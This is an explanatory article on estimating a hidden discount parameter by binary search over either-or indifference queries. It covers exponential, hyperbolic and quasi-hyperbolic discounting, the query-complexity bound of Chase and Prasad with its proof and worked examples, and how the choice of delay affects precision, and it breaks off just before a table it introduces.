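# Preference elicitation by indifference queries: finding a hidden preference parameter by binary search

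## What the method tries to learn, and the terms it uses

Preference elicitation by indifference queries measures a number that governs an agent's choices, such as how heavily the agent discounts the future, by asking only either-or questions. An analyst asks the questions, and the agent answering them can be a person, an animal or a computer program. Suppose the analyst offers 100 units of money next year or 50 now, and the agent prefers to wait. The analyst raises the immediate sum to 75, and the agent still prefers to wait. At 87.50, the agent takes the money now. The analyst lowers the sum to 81.25, which the agent also takes, and then tries 78.13 and 79.69, both of which the agent refuses. After six questions, the analyst knows that the agent switches from waiting to taking the money now at a sum between 79.69 and 81.25.

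That turning point is the indifference point, the size of one payoff at which the agent values both payoffs equally. Suppose it is 80. If the agent values money in proportion to its amount, a unit of money next year has 80/100, or 0.8, of the weight of a unit now. This quotient is the weight ratio, r. The analyst uses r to work out the hidden parameter, θ, the number that determines all of the agent's preferences within an assumed family.

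The analyst could also ask directly what sum now would be as good as 100 next year. This is called the matching design, and it is one of the three most common designs according to *Measuring Time Preferences* (Cohen, Ericson and colleagues, 2019), a review of research on how people trade the present against the future. One exact reply would replace the whole series of choices. But people often choose between offers and seldom have to name the sum that would make two offers equally good to them. Choices also work with agents that cannot name a sum. *In Search of the Preference Reversal Zone* (Glautier and colleagues, 2022) cites choice experiments on both pigeons and people.

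### Preferences and discount functions

Chase and Prasad (2018), in *Learning Time Dependent Choice*, describe an agent who chooses between plans. A plan is a list of payoffs, one for each of T dates. The agent's preference relation settles, for any two plans x and y, whether the agent finds x at least as good as y, which they write x ≽ y. If each plan is at least as good as the other, the agent is indifferent. Behind the relation stands a discount function D, which gives every date a weight, with smaller weights for later dates. The agent multiplies each payoff by the weight of its date and compares the totals:

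x ≽ y if and only if D(1)x₁ + … + D(T)x_T ≥ D(1)y₁ + … + D(T)y_T

Without further restrictions on D, the analyst would have to find a separate weight for every date. Each of the three standard families replaces these weights with a formula that has one or two unknown numbers. In the illustrations below, "now" is date 1 and "next year" is date 2. All three agents value 80 now as much as 100 next year, so they would have answered the opening questions identically.

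- Exponential discounting sets D(t) = δ^t, with the discount factor δ between 0 and 1. If δ = 0.8, the first three dates have weights 0.8, 0.64 and 0.512. Every further year of waiting takes away a fifth of the remaining value.
- Hyperbolic discounting sets D(t) = 1/(1 + tα), with the discount rate α above 0. If α = 1/3, the first three weights are 0.75, 0.6 and 0.5. The first year of waiting takes away a fifth of the value, the next a sixth, and later years less and less.
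- Quasi-hyperbolic discounting sets D(1) = 1 and D(t) = βδ^(t−1) for every later date, with β and δ both between 0 and 1. If β = 8/9 and δ = 0.9, the first three weights are 1, 0.8 and 0.72. The first year of waiting takes away a fifth, and each year after that a tenth.

Studies number dates differently, which can confuse comparisons between them. Chase and Prasad start at 1, whereas Cohen and colleagues count the delay from the present, so "now" is 0 and has weight 1. The choice does not affect the parameter for an exponential agent. Indifference between 80 now and 100 next year gives δ = 0.8 in both cases. For a hyperbolic agent, the same answer gives α = 1/3 if the dates start at 1 and α = 1/4 if they start at 0.

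### Preference reversal

The three agents start to give different answers when the analyst asks about more distant dates. For each agent, the table lists the earlier sum that is worth as much as 100 one year later, for dates 1 and 2 and for dates 11 and 12.

| Agent | Weights at dates 1 and 2 | Earlier sum worth 100 at date 2 | Weights at dates 11 and 12 | Earlier sum worth 100 at date 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
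| Exponential, δ = 0.8 | 0.800, 0.640 | 80 | 0.086, 0.069 | 80 |
| Hyperbolic, α = 1/3 | 0.750, 0.600 | 80 | 0.214, 0.200 | 93.3 |
| Quasi-hyperbolic, β = 8/9, δ = 0.9 | 1.000, 0.800 | 80 | 0.310, 0.279 | 90 |

Suppose the analyst offers a choice between 85 at one date and 100 a year later. With dates 1 and 2, all three agents take the 85. With dates 11 and 12, the exponential agent still takes the 85, but the other two prefer to wait for the 100. Ten years later, those same payoffs are due now and next year, and the two agents who preferred to wait switch to the 85. This switch from the larger, later payoff to the smaller, sooner one as both draw near is called a preference reversal. It requires the agent to weigh payoffs by their distance from the moment of each choice, not from a fixed date.

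Cohen and colleagues show why an exponential discounter's preferences don't reverse as time passes. At time t, the weight on a payoff at date s + τ relative to one at date s is δ^(s+τ−t)/δ^(s−t) = δ^τ, which depends only on the gap τ between the two payoffs. If weights depend only on distance from the present, and the agent adds up discounted values, then exponential discounting is the only form under which preferences never change merely because time has passed. Under quasi-hyperbolic discounting, a payoff two periods away is worth δ times an equal payoff one period away. When the nearer payoff becomes immediate, the later one is worth only βδ times as much, and this drop from δ to βδ can reverse the agent's preferences.

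A reversal is weaker evidence against exponential discounting than this algebra suggests, because the algebra uses the same δ for both payoffs. People tend to discount small sums faster than large ones, and Glautier and colleagues point out that an exponential agent who does this can also reverse. They estimated discount rates for 107 people and used them to predict the delays at which each person should reverse. Very few reversals occurred at the delays predicted by either the hyperbolic or the exponential model. Most participants took the smaller, sooner sum both times, so the reversals may well occur at shorter delays than the models predicted.

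### Binary search and error tolerance

The immediate sums range from 0 to 100. The agent rejects the low ones in favor of waiting and accepts the high ones. Because more money is always better, a single threshold, the indifference point, separates the two groups. Binary search finds it by repeatedly asking about the midpoint of the remaining range. If the agent refuses the midpoint, the indifference point must be higher, so the analyst discards the lower half; if the agent accepts, the analyst discards the upper half.

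Learning theorists, who study how much data an inference needs, call a question a query, and a membership query when the analyst may ask any question at any time. Every query halves the interval, so n queries shrink a range of 100 to 100/2^n, which is about 1.6 after six queries and less than 0.1 after ten. Starting at 0 and climbing in steps of 0.1 could take hundreds of queries to reach the same precision.

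The error tolerance, ε, is the largest error in the parameter that the analyst accepts. The same error in the indifference point can produce different errors in different parameters. Suppose the analyst settles on 81 when the truth is 80. In the exponential family, the estimate of δ moves from 0.80 to 0.81. In the hyperbolic family, with dates numbered from 1, the estimate of α moves from 0.333 to 0.306, nearly three times as far. The analyst therefore has to convert ε into a tolerance for the indifference point before deciding when to stop. The query complexity is the number of queries needed to estimate the parameter to within ε. Chase and Prasad prove that it grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, so halving the tolerance requires about one more query.

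### What the basic method assumes

The conversion from answers to a parameter rests on three assumptions:

1. The analyst knows the family to which the agent's preferences belong, and lacks only the parameter.
2. The agent values each payoff in proportion to its size, so that 200 units on a given date count for exactly twice as much as 100.
3. The agent answers truthfully and without error.

The opening exchange shows how much the method depends on the first assumption. An indifference point of 80 is compatible with δ = 0.8, with α = 1/3, and with any β and δ whose product is 0.8. The six answers don't favor one family over another, so the analyst has to assume a family or test it with questions about other dates.

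Assuming that value is proportional to the amount of money lets the analyst read 80/100 as a ratio of weights. Economists usually assume instead that each additional unit of money adds a little less value than the one before. The ratio of the sums would then reflect both the agent's impatience and the shrinking value of extra money.

Chase and Prasad assume the agent is truthful and ask how quickly the analyst can learn. They distinguish this problem from mechanism design, the part of economics that tries to construct rules under which agents have reason to tell the truth. Error-free answers matter just as much as truthful ones, because binary search never returns to a half it has discarded. If the agent in the example had taken the 50 by mistake and answered everything else correctly, the search would have closed in on a value just under 50.

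Chase and Prasad do not assume that people actually perform these calculations. They call the parameters "stylized" and defend them by saying that they often describe behavior accurately. The assumptions are also stylized, and define an idealized agent about whom one can prove results.

### Where the method comes from

The families of discount functions are older than the binary search method. Paul Samuelson introduced exponential discounting in 1937. In 1955, Robert Strotz examined the inconsistent plans that other discount functions produce. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the quasi-hyperbolic form in 1968 to describe how one generation weighs the welfare of later ones, and David Laibson's 1997 work helped establish it as a model of a single person's impatience.

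The method of adjusting an offer until the agent is indifferent comes from psychology. James Mazur used it in 1987 in the work that gave the field its standard hyperbolic formula. In his adjusting-delay procedure, the experimenter fixes two rewards and the delay to one of them, then varies the other delay until the agent picks both options equally often. Later experimenters more often adjust the amount. *Age, income, and the discounting of delayed and probabilistic rewards* describes a typical sequence. A participant who prefers $2,500 in a year to $1,250 now is next offered $1,875 now. If the participant accepts that, the next offer is $1,563. Each adjustment is half the size of the last, so the procedure is a binary search, and six choices narrow the range to about $39. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel*, a brain-stimulation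 experiment, calls the same procedure binary search and sets each offer midway between the last sum the participant accepted and the last one the participant rejected.

Economists came to rely on the multiple price list, a fixed list of choices between one constant option and a rising series of amounts. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, the participant compares $10 today with $11 tomorrow, then with $12, then with $13, and the analyst looks for the row where the participant switches to the later payment. The list gives the same kind of information as binary search, but its questions do not depend on earlier answers.

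Chase and Prasad brought the problem into learning theory in 2018. They class the search itself among "very naive algorithms". Their contribution was to state conditions on the family of preferences under which it works and to prove how many queries are enough.

### What the parameter is for

An analyst who has found the parameter can predict choices that the agent has not yet faced. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.8 must choose between 50 at date 2 and 75 at date 4, a date the analyst never asked about. The weighted values are 0.64 × 50 = 32 and 0.41 × 75 = 30.7, so the agent should take the 50. This prediction depends on the assumed family, however. The hyperbolic agent with α = 1/3, who gave the same answers in the opening exchange, values the two payoffs at 30 and 32.1 and should wait for the 75.

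For an artificial agent, the method can recover a discount function that describes the behavior of the whole system. In *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, researchers applied a version of Mazur's procedure to a simulated agent that learns from rewards, and plotted the adjusted delay against the fixed one. The slope of the line equaled the ratio of the two rewards, as expected under hyperbolic discounting. Exponential discounting would give a slope of 1, whatever the rewards.

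People's measured preferences predict similar choices well, but predict their behavior in everyday life much less well. Cohen and colleagues found that measures of time preference almost always explain less than 5 percent of the variation between people in economic behavior that involves tradeoffs between the present and the future. They expect better measurement to raise that figure, but not by much, because such behavior depends on many things besides a general attitude to time.

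## The search, step by step, and its error guarantee

The six answers in the opening example narrowed the indifference point to a range about 1.6 units wide. Chase and Prasad prove that, for a large class of preferences, the analyst can keep halving the range until the parameter itself is known to within any chosen tolerance, and they give an upper limit on the number of queries needed. The result is Proposition 3.6 in their September 2018 preprint and Proposition 9 in the 2019 conference version.

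### The proposition

The class includes more than discounting. Each date t has a weight g(t, θ), and the analyst knows the formula g but not the parameter θ. The agent still compares weighted totals, but the weights need not fall over time as they do under discounting.

The analyst selects two dates, t₁ and t₂, and asks about no others. The weight ratio is then

r(θ) = g(t₁, θ) / g(t₂, θ)

and it has to meet two conditions:

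- There is a finite ratio bound M, so that r(θ) never exceeds M for any admissible θ (any value that the family allows).
- There is a finite inverse-Lipschitz constant C, so that |θ − θ′| ≤ C·|r(θ) − r(θ′)| for any two admissible parameters θ and θ′.

A finite M gives the search an upper end by limiting how high the offers may have to go. C limits how much an error in the ratio can grow when the analyst converts the ratio into an estimate of θ. Without a finite C, a tiny error in the ratio could become a large error in θ.

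Chase and Prasad show that, under these conditions, for every ε > 0 there is an algorithm that asks O(log(MC/ε)) membership queries and returns an estimate θ′ with |θ − θ′| ≤ ε. The number of queries therefore grows no faster than a constant multiple of log(MC/ε). The bound in the preprint is O(log 1/ε), which is the same result with M and C treated as constants.

### The algorithm

All the queries have the same form. The agent can have a payoff ρ at date t₁ and nothing at any other date, or a payoff b at date t₂ and nothing at any other date. The analyst keeps ρ fixed and varies b. The agent is indifferent when the two weighted payoffs are equal:

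g(t₂, θ)·b = g(t₁, θ)·ρ, and therefore b = ρ·r(θ)

In the opening example, ρ was the 100 units due next year and b was the sum offered now. The subscripts are labels and do not show order in time, since t₁ was the later date in that example.

1. Choose the tolerance ε, the dates t₁ and t₂, and the fixed payoff ρ.
2. Compute the grid width η = ρε/C. Divide the interval [0, Mρ] into equal cells no wider than η, using a power of two for the number of cells so that repeated halving always lands on a boundary between cells.
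3. Start with the whole interval [0, Mρ] as the bracket, the range that must contain the indifference point.
4. Set b to the midpoint of the bracket and ask whether b at t₂ is at least as good as ρ at t₁.
5. If the agent answers no, the indifference point is higher, and b becomes the lower end of the bracket. If the agent answers yes, b becomes the upper end.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until the bracket is a single cell.
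7. Pick a value b′ in that cell, such as its midpoint, and solve r(θ′) = b′/ρ for the estimate θ′.

The equation in the last step may have no solution if b′/ρ falls just outside the ratios the family can produce. In that case, the analyst can choose any admissible θ′ whose ratio, multiplied by ρ, lies in the final cell. At least one such θ′ exists because the true parameter meets this condition.

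### A worked example

Suppose an exponential agent has δ = 0.83. The analyst does not know this and wants to find δ to within 0.01. The fixed payoff is 100 units at date 2, and the offers are for date 1. The weight ratio is δ²/δ = δ, which is always below 1, so M = 1. An error in the ratio is an error of the same size in δ, so C = 1. The search interval is [0, 100], and the grid width is 100 × 0.01 / 1 = 1. Six halvings would leave a bracket 1.56 wide, which is wider than the grid width, so the search needs seven, which leave a bracket 0.78 wide.

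The weights are 0.83 at date 1 and 0.6889 at date 2, so the agent values the later payoff at 68.89 and takes any earlier offer worth at least that much.

| Query | Offer at date 1 | Weighted value of the offer | Answer | Bracket after the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 41.50 | Waits for the 100 | [50, 100] |
| 2 | 75 | 62.25 | Waits for the 100 | [75, 100] |
| 3 | 87.5 | 72.63 | Takes the offer | [75, 87.5] |
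| 4 | 81.25 | 67.44 | Waits for the 100 | [81.25, 87.5] |
| 5 | 84.375 | 70.03 | Takes the offer | [81.25, 84.375] |
| 6 | 82.8125 | 68.73 | Waits for the 100 | [82.8125, 84.375] |
| 7 | 83.59375 | 69.38 | Takes the offer | [82.8125, 83.59375] |

The midpoint of the last bracket is about 83.2, so the analyst estimates δ at 0.832. The actual error is 0.002. The analyst does not know this error, but knows that δ lies between 0.828 and 0.836, so the estimate is off by at most 0.004.

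The first three answers are the same as those of the agent in the opening example, whose δ was 0.8. The two agents differ on the offer of 81.25, which the earlier agent took and this one doesn't, choosing to wait. Each answer gives the next binary digit of δ, with 1 for waiting and 0 for taking the offer. The seven answers are 1101010, and 0.83 in binary begins 0.1101010.

The guarantee limits the error in δ, but the same error in δ can affect some predictions more than others. Suppose the true δ is 0.83 and the estimate is 0.832. For a choice between 100 at date 2 and an offer at date 1, the analyst mispredicts only if the offer lies between 83, the true switching point, and 83.2, the estimated one. If the 100 arrives at date 11 instead, the true switching point is 15.5 and the estimated one is 15.9. The error grows from about a quarter of a percent of the switching point to about 2.5 percent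 because discounting over ten years raises δ to the tenth power.

Chase and Prasad still consider the distance between the estimated and true parameters a reasonable measure of error. The analyst writes the questions, so there is no natural population of choices in which to count mistakes. They add that when such a population exists, an estimate close to the true parameter is wrong about only a small share of those choices.

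### Why the error is at most ε

Let b* denote the true indifference point and θ the true parameter. The proof requires b* to lie inside the search interval at the start. Since b* = ρ·r(θ) and r(θ) is at most M, b* is at most Mρ. With positive weights, b* is also above 0. If the answers are correct, each one removes only offers on the wrong side of b*, and the final cell contains both b* and the analyst's choice b′.

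The bound follows in five lines:

1. |θ − θ′| ≤ C·|r(θ) − r(θ′)|, by the definition of C.
2. C·|r(θ) − r(θ′)| = C·|b*/ρ − b′/ρ|, because b* = ρ·r(θ) and the analyst chose θ′ to make b′ = ρ·r(θ′).
3. C·|b*/ρ − b′/ρ| = (C/ρ)·|b* − b′|, by taking out the common factor.
4. (C/ρ)·|b* − b′| ≤ Cη/ρ, because b* and b′ lie in the same cell, which is no wider than η.
5. Cη/ρ ≤ ε, because η is no larger than ρε/C.

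If the final equation has no exact solution and the analyst uses another θ′ from the cell, the proof is the same with b′ replaced by ρ·r(θ′).

In the preprint, Chase and Prasad lay the grid over [0, Mρ] but describe the search as running over [ρ, Mρ]. The shorter interval contains the indifference point only if r(θ) is at least 1, meaning date t₁ weighs at least as much as date t₂. In the worked example, M is 1, so [ρ, Mρ] shrinks to the single value 100 and misses the indifference point at 83. The conference version uses [0, Mρ] in both places, and this interval works in general. Swapping the two dates would not fix the shorter interval for this family, because the ratio would become 1/δ, which is always above 1 but has no finite upper bound when δ can be arbitrarily close to 0.

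An analyst who knows more about the agent can start with a smaller interval. If they are certain that δ is above 0.5, they can start the search at [50, 100] and skip the first query.

### Counting the queries

The interval has length Mρ and each cell may be up to ρε/C wide, so the analyst needs at least

Mρ ÷ (ρε/C) = MC/ε

cells. Each query halves the number of cells that remain. The search therefore ends after n queries, where n is the smallest whole number for which 2^n is at least MC/ε:

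n = ⌈log₂(MC/ε)⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. In the example, MC/ε = 100 and log₂ 100 is about 6.6, so the search takes 7 queries. A tolerance of 0.001 would require 10 queries, and a tolerance of one in a million would require 20.

The formula is slightly conservative because it allows b′ to be anywhere in the final cell, while the midpoint of a cell is never more than half a cell from the indifference point. When r(θ′) can match the midpoint exactly, cells twice as wide give the same guarantee with one fewer query. The example could have ended after six queries, with the bracket [82.8125, 84.375] and an estimate of 0.836, which is within 0.01 of the true value.

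The fixed payoff ρ does not affect the number of queries. If the analyst offers 1,000 units at date 2 instead of 100, the interval is ten times as long, but the cells can also be ten times as wide, so the search still takes seven queries. In practice, ρ has to be large enough that the analyst can actually make the offers. With a fixed payoff of one dollar, the example would require offers that differ by less than a cent.

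The number of queries does not depend on the number of dates T either. Every query involves only t₁ and t₂, and once the analyst knows θ, the formula gives the weights of all the other dates.

M and C do affect the count, though only through their logarithms. Consider a hyperbolic agent whose α lies between 0 and 1, with the same dates as in the example. The ratio is r(α) = (1 + α)/(1 + 2α), and a little algebra gives

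|α − α′| = (1 + 2α)(1 + 2α′)·|r(α) − r(α′)|

Neither factor in front can exceed 3, so C = 9, and M is again 1. For a tolerance of 0.01, MC/ε is 900, so the search takes ten queries, three more than for the exponential agent.

The search needs so few questions because the analyst can choose each offer after hearing the previous answer. A multiple price list with the precision of the worked example would need 127 rows, one for every boundary between cells. According to *A Competitive Algorithm for Agnostic Active Learning* (2023), an analyst who cannot choose the questions needs a number of observations proportional to 1/ε to learn a threshold, compared with log(1/ε) for binary search.

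### Why better questions would save little

Counting the possible answers shows that no strategy can learn the parameter with far fewer questions than the simple one of choosing payoffs that halve the remaining range.

Suppose the analyst asks n questions, each with two possible answers. There are at most 2^n different sequences of answers. An analyst who follows a fixed rule produces one estimate for each sequence, and so has at most 2^n estimates to give. Each estimate is good enough only for parameters within ε on either side, a stretch of length 2ε. If the admissible parameters fill a range of length L, the stretches must cover all of it:

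2^n × 2ε ≥ L, and therefore n ≥ log₂(L/2ε)

For δ between 0 and 1 and a tolerance ε of 0.01, the minimum is log₂ 50, or about 5.6, so the analyst needs at least six questions. With fewer, some agents would have a parameter more than ε away from every estimate the analyst could give. Binary search with the midpoint as the estimate uses exactly six.

This argument doesn't depend on payoffs or dates, and it holds even if the analyst may ask questions like "Is your δ one of the numbers on this list?" Kulkarni, Mitter and Tsitsiklis (1990), in *Active Learning Using Arbitrary Binary Valued Queries*, proved a general version for a learner who may ask any yes-or-no question and adapt it to earlier answers. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of balls of radius ε that cover the set of possibilities. On a line, a ball is an interval of length 2ε. A learner who follows a fixed rule needs at least ⌈log₂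 N(ε)⌉ questions, and that many are enough. Kulkarni and colleagues compare the task to writing a binary code in which every possibility has its own code word and the longest word is as short as possible. The string 1101010 in the worked example is such a code word.

Letting the learner fail often saves the analyst very few questions. One strategy is to discard a random half of the candidate estimates and search only among the rest, which saves one question and fails up to half the time. The paper's lower limit on the number of questions for such learners uses balls of radius 2ε instead of ε, which on a line reduces the limit by about one more question.

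For families other than the exponential, binary search over payoffs can take more than one query above the minimum. The gap between ⌈log₂(MC/ε)⌉ and ⌈log₂(L/2ε)⌉ is about log₂(2MC/L), which does not grow as ε shrinks. For the hyperbolic agent with α between 0 and 1, the search over payoffs takes ten queries, while the minimum is six.

The analyst can close this gap by halving the range of α instead of the range of payoffs. The first query tests α = 0.5, for which the ratio is 0.75, so the analyst offers 75. If the agent refuses, the true ratio is above 0.75 and α is below 0.5, so the analyst next tests α = 0.25 with an offer of 83.33. Six such queries leave a range of 1/64, and its midpoint is within 0.008 of the true α. But the offers lie close together wherever the ratio changes slowly. Near α = 1, moving α by 0.01 moves the indifference point by only about 0.11 units, and the agent must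 judge differences that small correctly. The number of queries no longer depends on the constant C, but the precision each query requires does.

Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, study agents who score each option and accept a lottery if its expected score reaches a threshold. If a lottery mixes an option the agent rejects with one it accepts, the agent switches from rejecting to accepting exactly once as the probability of the acceptable option rises, so binary search can find the switch. The paper proves that the number of queries needed to find a lottery every agent accepts must also grow at least logarithmically with the required precision, even for algorithms that choose queries at random.

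Teh and Goldberg (2026) apply the counting argument in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries* to agents who judge lotteries over m options. The number of agents with different acceptance boundaries grows as a power of the precision, with an exponent proportional to m. Since each query has two possible answers, the number of queries needed per agent grows at least in proportion to m times the logarithm of the precision.

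The guarantee includes a tolerance because no fixed number of yes-or-no queries can find every δ exactly. A finite number of answers can distinguish only finitely many values, and δ can take infinitely many. Exact recovery becomes possible when δ has only finitely many possible values. If the analyst in the worked example knew that δ had two decimal places, the seven answers would identify it as 0.83, the only such number between 0.828 and 0.836. Choo and colleagues similarly assume that every score and threshold is a multiple of a fixed step. If the step is 0.01, the switching probability is a fraction with a denominator of at most 100. Any two different fractions of this kind are at least 1/9,900 apart, so 14 halvings are enough to isolate one.

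### When the agent can answer "indifferent"

The algorithm's yes-or-no query already handles ties. An agent who finds b and ρ equally good answers yes, since b is at least as good as ρ, and b becomes the upper end of the bracket. The agent then refuses every lower offer, so this indifference point remains the upper end until the search stops, and the error bound holds.

If the agent may also answer "indifferent", that answer ends the search with no error, because it establishes that b = ρ·r(θ). An agent with δ = 0.75 would give it at the second query of the worked example. But an agent can give it within seven halvings of [0, 100] only if δ is one of 127 values, one for each possible offer. The agent with δ = 0.83 would never give it, because 0.83 cannot be written as a fraction whose denominator is a power of two. The worst-case number of queries therefore does not change.

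The third answer, "indifferent", does not lower the minimum number of queries either. Three answers per query give up to 3^n sequences, and log₃ 50 is about 3.6, which suggests that four queries could replace six. But when a query offers two payoffs at different dates, only one exact value of δ leads to the answer "indifferent". Apart from those isolated values, the agent's answers still form at most 2^n sequences, and the corresponding estimates still have to cover almost the whole range. Chase and Prasad consider reports of indifference only for an analyst who does not choose the questions, and find that their bounds for that case still hold.

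People may also say "indifferent" whenever two payoffs are close. Suppose someone waits for the 100 when the offer is below 80, takes the offer when it is above 86, and says "indifferent" in between. The first three answers are the same as before, and the fourth, at 81.25, is "indifferent". The analyst must then find two edges, the lower between 75 and 81.25 and the upper between 81.25 and 87.5. Locating each edge as precisely as in the worked example takes three more queries, so the total is ten instead of seven. The result is a range of payoffs, which gives a range for δ of about 0.80 to 0.86.

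## The conditions the guarantee needs

The limit of ⌈log₂(MC/ε)⌉ queries is useful only if the ratio bound M and the inverse-Lipschitz constant C are both finite. Whether they are depends on the family of preferences, the range of parameters the analyst allows, the two dates, and which of the two payoffs the analyst varies. Chase and Prasad require only that some pair of dates meet both conditions, so an analyst who picks another pair can lose the guarantee even for a family that qualifies. Their assumption that the analyst knows the formula for the weights matters as much as the two numbered conditions, though they mention it only in a footnote.

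### A search with no upper end

In the worked example, the agent discounts exponentially and the two dates are consecutive. The analyst varied the earlier payoff, and the weight ratio, δ, could not exceed 1.

Suppose the analyst instead fixes 100 units at the earlier date and varies the later payoff. The weight ratio is now 1/δ. An agent with δ = 0.5 is indifferent at 200, an agent with δ = 0.1 at 1,000, and an agent with δ = 0.01 at 10,000. Because δ can be arbitrarily close to 0, M is infinite and no upper end is high enough for every agent. If the analyst stops at 1,000, an agent with δ = 0.05 refuses every offer, which is the only warning that the upper end is too low. The bracket closes just below 1,000, and the analyst reports a δ of about 0.1, twice the true value.

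C = 1 works here as before, because |δ − δ′| = δδ′·|1/δ − 1/δ′| for any two discount factors, and δδ′ is less than 1.

Experiments that vary the later payoff have to cap it. *Utility Engineering* (2025), a study of the preferences of language models, compares $1,000 now with up to $30,000 later, at delays of up to 60 months. An exponential agent who discounts by more than about 5.5 percent a month would refuse even the largest offer at the longest delay.

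An analyst who is sure that δ is at least 0.2 can set M = 5 and stop at 500. An analyst without such knowledge can use the error tolerance to decide where to stop. If ε = 0.01, the analyst can stop at 10,000, because an agent who refuses 10,000 has a δ below 0.01, so an estimate of 0.005 is close enough. With M = 100, the search takes 14 queries, twice as many as when the analyst varies the earlier payoff. A finite M is therefore sufficient for the guarantee, but not always necessary.

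### A curve read backwards

The inverse-Lipschitz condition concerns the last step of the procedure, in which the analyst converts a ratio into a parameter. The relationship between the two can be drawn as a curve, with the parameter on the horizontal axis and the weight ratio on the vertical axis. The ratio for a known parameter is the height of the curve at that parameter.

The search leaves a short interval of indifference points on the vertical axis, and the analyst uses the curve to find the matching interval of parameters on the horizontal axis. The flatter the curve, the wider the parameter interval, so a nearly flat curve leaves a wide range of possible parameters even when the indifference point is known very precisely. For a smooth curve that only rises or only falls, the best possible C is 1 divided by the smallest absolute slope.

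The condition also rules out weight ratios that switch between rising and falling as θ increases. Suppose the ratio were θ(1 − θ). Agents with θ = 0.2 and θ = 0.8 would both have a ratio of 0.16, so they would answer every query about those two dates identically. The inequality would require 0.6 ≤ C × 0, which no C satisfies.

For an exponential agent and consecutive dates, the curve is the straight line r = δ, which meets both conditions. If the dates are two periods apart, the curve is r = δ², which fails the second condition because it flattens as δ approaches zero. Discount factors of 0.01 and 0.02 differ by 0.01, but their ratios differ by only 0.0003, so C would have to be at least 33. Pairs closer to zero require a larger C, and no finite value works for every δ between 0 and 1.

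Flat curves are a problem outside discounting too. Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, simulated experiments on choices between lotteries. In some of them the payoffs varied little, and changing the curvature of an agent's valuation of money had little effect on the agent's answers. Small amounts of noise then greatly changed the estimates of curvature from these answers.

A related condition appears in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behavior and represents them as a reward function, a score for each step the agent can take. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, call a model of behavior "separating" if reward functions that are far apart always lead to behavior that is far apart. They prove that small errors in the observed behavior are harmless exactly when the model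 is separating. They also prove that no continuous model is separating when the distance between reward functions is measured by how differently they rank courses of action. Two of the three most common models in the field are continuous. The analyst who asks about two dates has a much easier task, because only one number is unknown and the analyst can choose dates at which the curve is steep.

### How far apart the dates should be

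When the two payoffs are k periods apart and the analyst varies the earlier one, an exponential agent's weight ratio is δ^k. The slope of this curve is kδ^(k−1). If the analyst knows that δ is at least δmin, the slope is smallest at δmin, and therefore

C = 1/(k·δmin^(k−1))

For k = 1 this gives C = 1, whatever δmin is. For longer delays, C grows without limit as δmin approaches 0, as in the example with δ².

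Away from zero, a longer delay can make the curve much steeper. The table shows the slope for three agents. A slope of 10 means a small error in the ratio produces an error one-tenth as large in δ.

| Delay in periods | δ = 0.8 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.34 | 3.87 | 9.14 |
| 30 | 0.05 | 1.41 | 22.4 |
| 100 | less than 0.000001 | 0.003 | 37.0 |

For each agent, the slope rises with the delay and then falls. To find the peak, take the logarithm of the slope, ln k + (k − 1)·ln δ, and set its derivative with respect to k to zero. This gives 1/k + ln δ = 0, and so

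k = 1/ln(1/δ)

At this delay, δ^k equals 1/e, or about 0.37, so the most informative delay is the one over which the later payoff loses about 63 percent of its value. If the delay is much shorter, patient agents all value the later payoff at nearly its full amount, and if it is much longer, impatient agents all value it at nearly nothing.

For δ = 0.99, the indifference point is most sensitive to δ at a delay of 99.5 periods. Suppose the fixed payoff is 100 units and the analyst misjudges the indifference point by a small amount. The error in δ is about 37 times smaller with a delay of 100 periods than with a delay of one. For an impatient agent, a long delay can instead make the error larger. If δ = 0.8 and the delay is 30 periods, the agent is indifferent at 0.12 units, and the same small misjudgment produces an error in δ about 22 times as large as with a delay of one.

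The analyst does not know δ in advance, so the guarantee has to use the worst case. Suppose the analyst knows only that δ is at least 0.95 and wants to estimate it to within 0.001.

| Delay in periods | C | Queries needed | Widest cell allowed, for a fixed payoff of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.13 | 8 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1.60 | 11 | 0.06 |

The delay of 100 periods, which was ideal for δ = 0.99, gives the worst guarantee of the three because δ might be 0.95. Changing the delay hardly affects the number of queries, but it has a larger effect on how finely the agent must judge the offers. The final offers can be 0.75 units apart at a delay of 20 periods, but must be 0.1 units apart at a delay of 1 period.

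An analyst can also adjust the delay partway through the questioning. A few queries at a short delay give a rough estimate of δ, which the analyst can use in the formula to choose a better delay for the rest. Software for Bayesian experimental design automates this kind of choice by starting from a probability distribution over the parameter and searching for questions whose answers should be most informative. *Step-DAD* (2025) applies such software to hyperbolic agents, choosing both the sum and the delay, and reports that adaptive questions yield more information than a list fixed in advance.

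For a hyperbolic agent and an earlier payoff due immediately (date 0), the ratio is 1/(1 + kα). The magnitude of its slope with respect to α is k/(1 + kα)², which is largest at a delay of k = 1/α, when the later payoff has lost half its value. *TestBED* (2026), a toolkit for experimental design, follows the same principle. Before any training, it draws delays centered on 1 divided by the average discount rate the analyst expects, so that the rate times the delay stays "at an informative scale".

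### Why hyperbolic discounting needs an upper limit on α

For a hyperbolic agent, let t₁ again be the date of the fixed payoff and t₂ the date of the payoff that varies, with t₁ later than t₂. The weight ratio is

r(α) = (1 + t₂α)/(1 + t₁α)

To find C, subtract the ratio for α′ from the ratio for α and put both over a common denominator. Most terms in the numerator cancel, which leaves

r(α) − r(α′) = (t₁ − t₂)(α′ − α) / [(1 + t₁α)(1 + t₁α′)]

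Rearranging gives

|α − α′| = [(1 + t₁α)(1 + t₁α′)/(t₁ − t₂)] · |r(α) − r(α′)|

If α and α′ lie between 0 and some upper limit A, neither factor in the numerator of the square bracket exceeds 1 + t₁A. Therefore

C = (1 + t₁A)²/(t₁ − t₂)

No smaller constant works, because both parameters can be arbitrarily close to A. With dates 1 and 2 and A = 1, the formula gives 9, the value used in the previous section.

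C grows roughly as the square of A. The next table uses dates 1 and 2, a fixed payoff of 100 and a tolerance of 0.01 in α.

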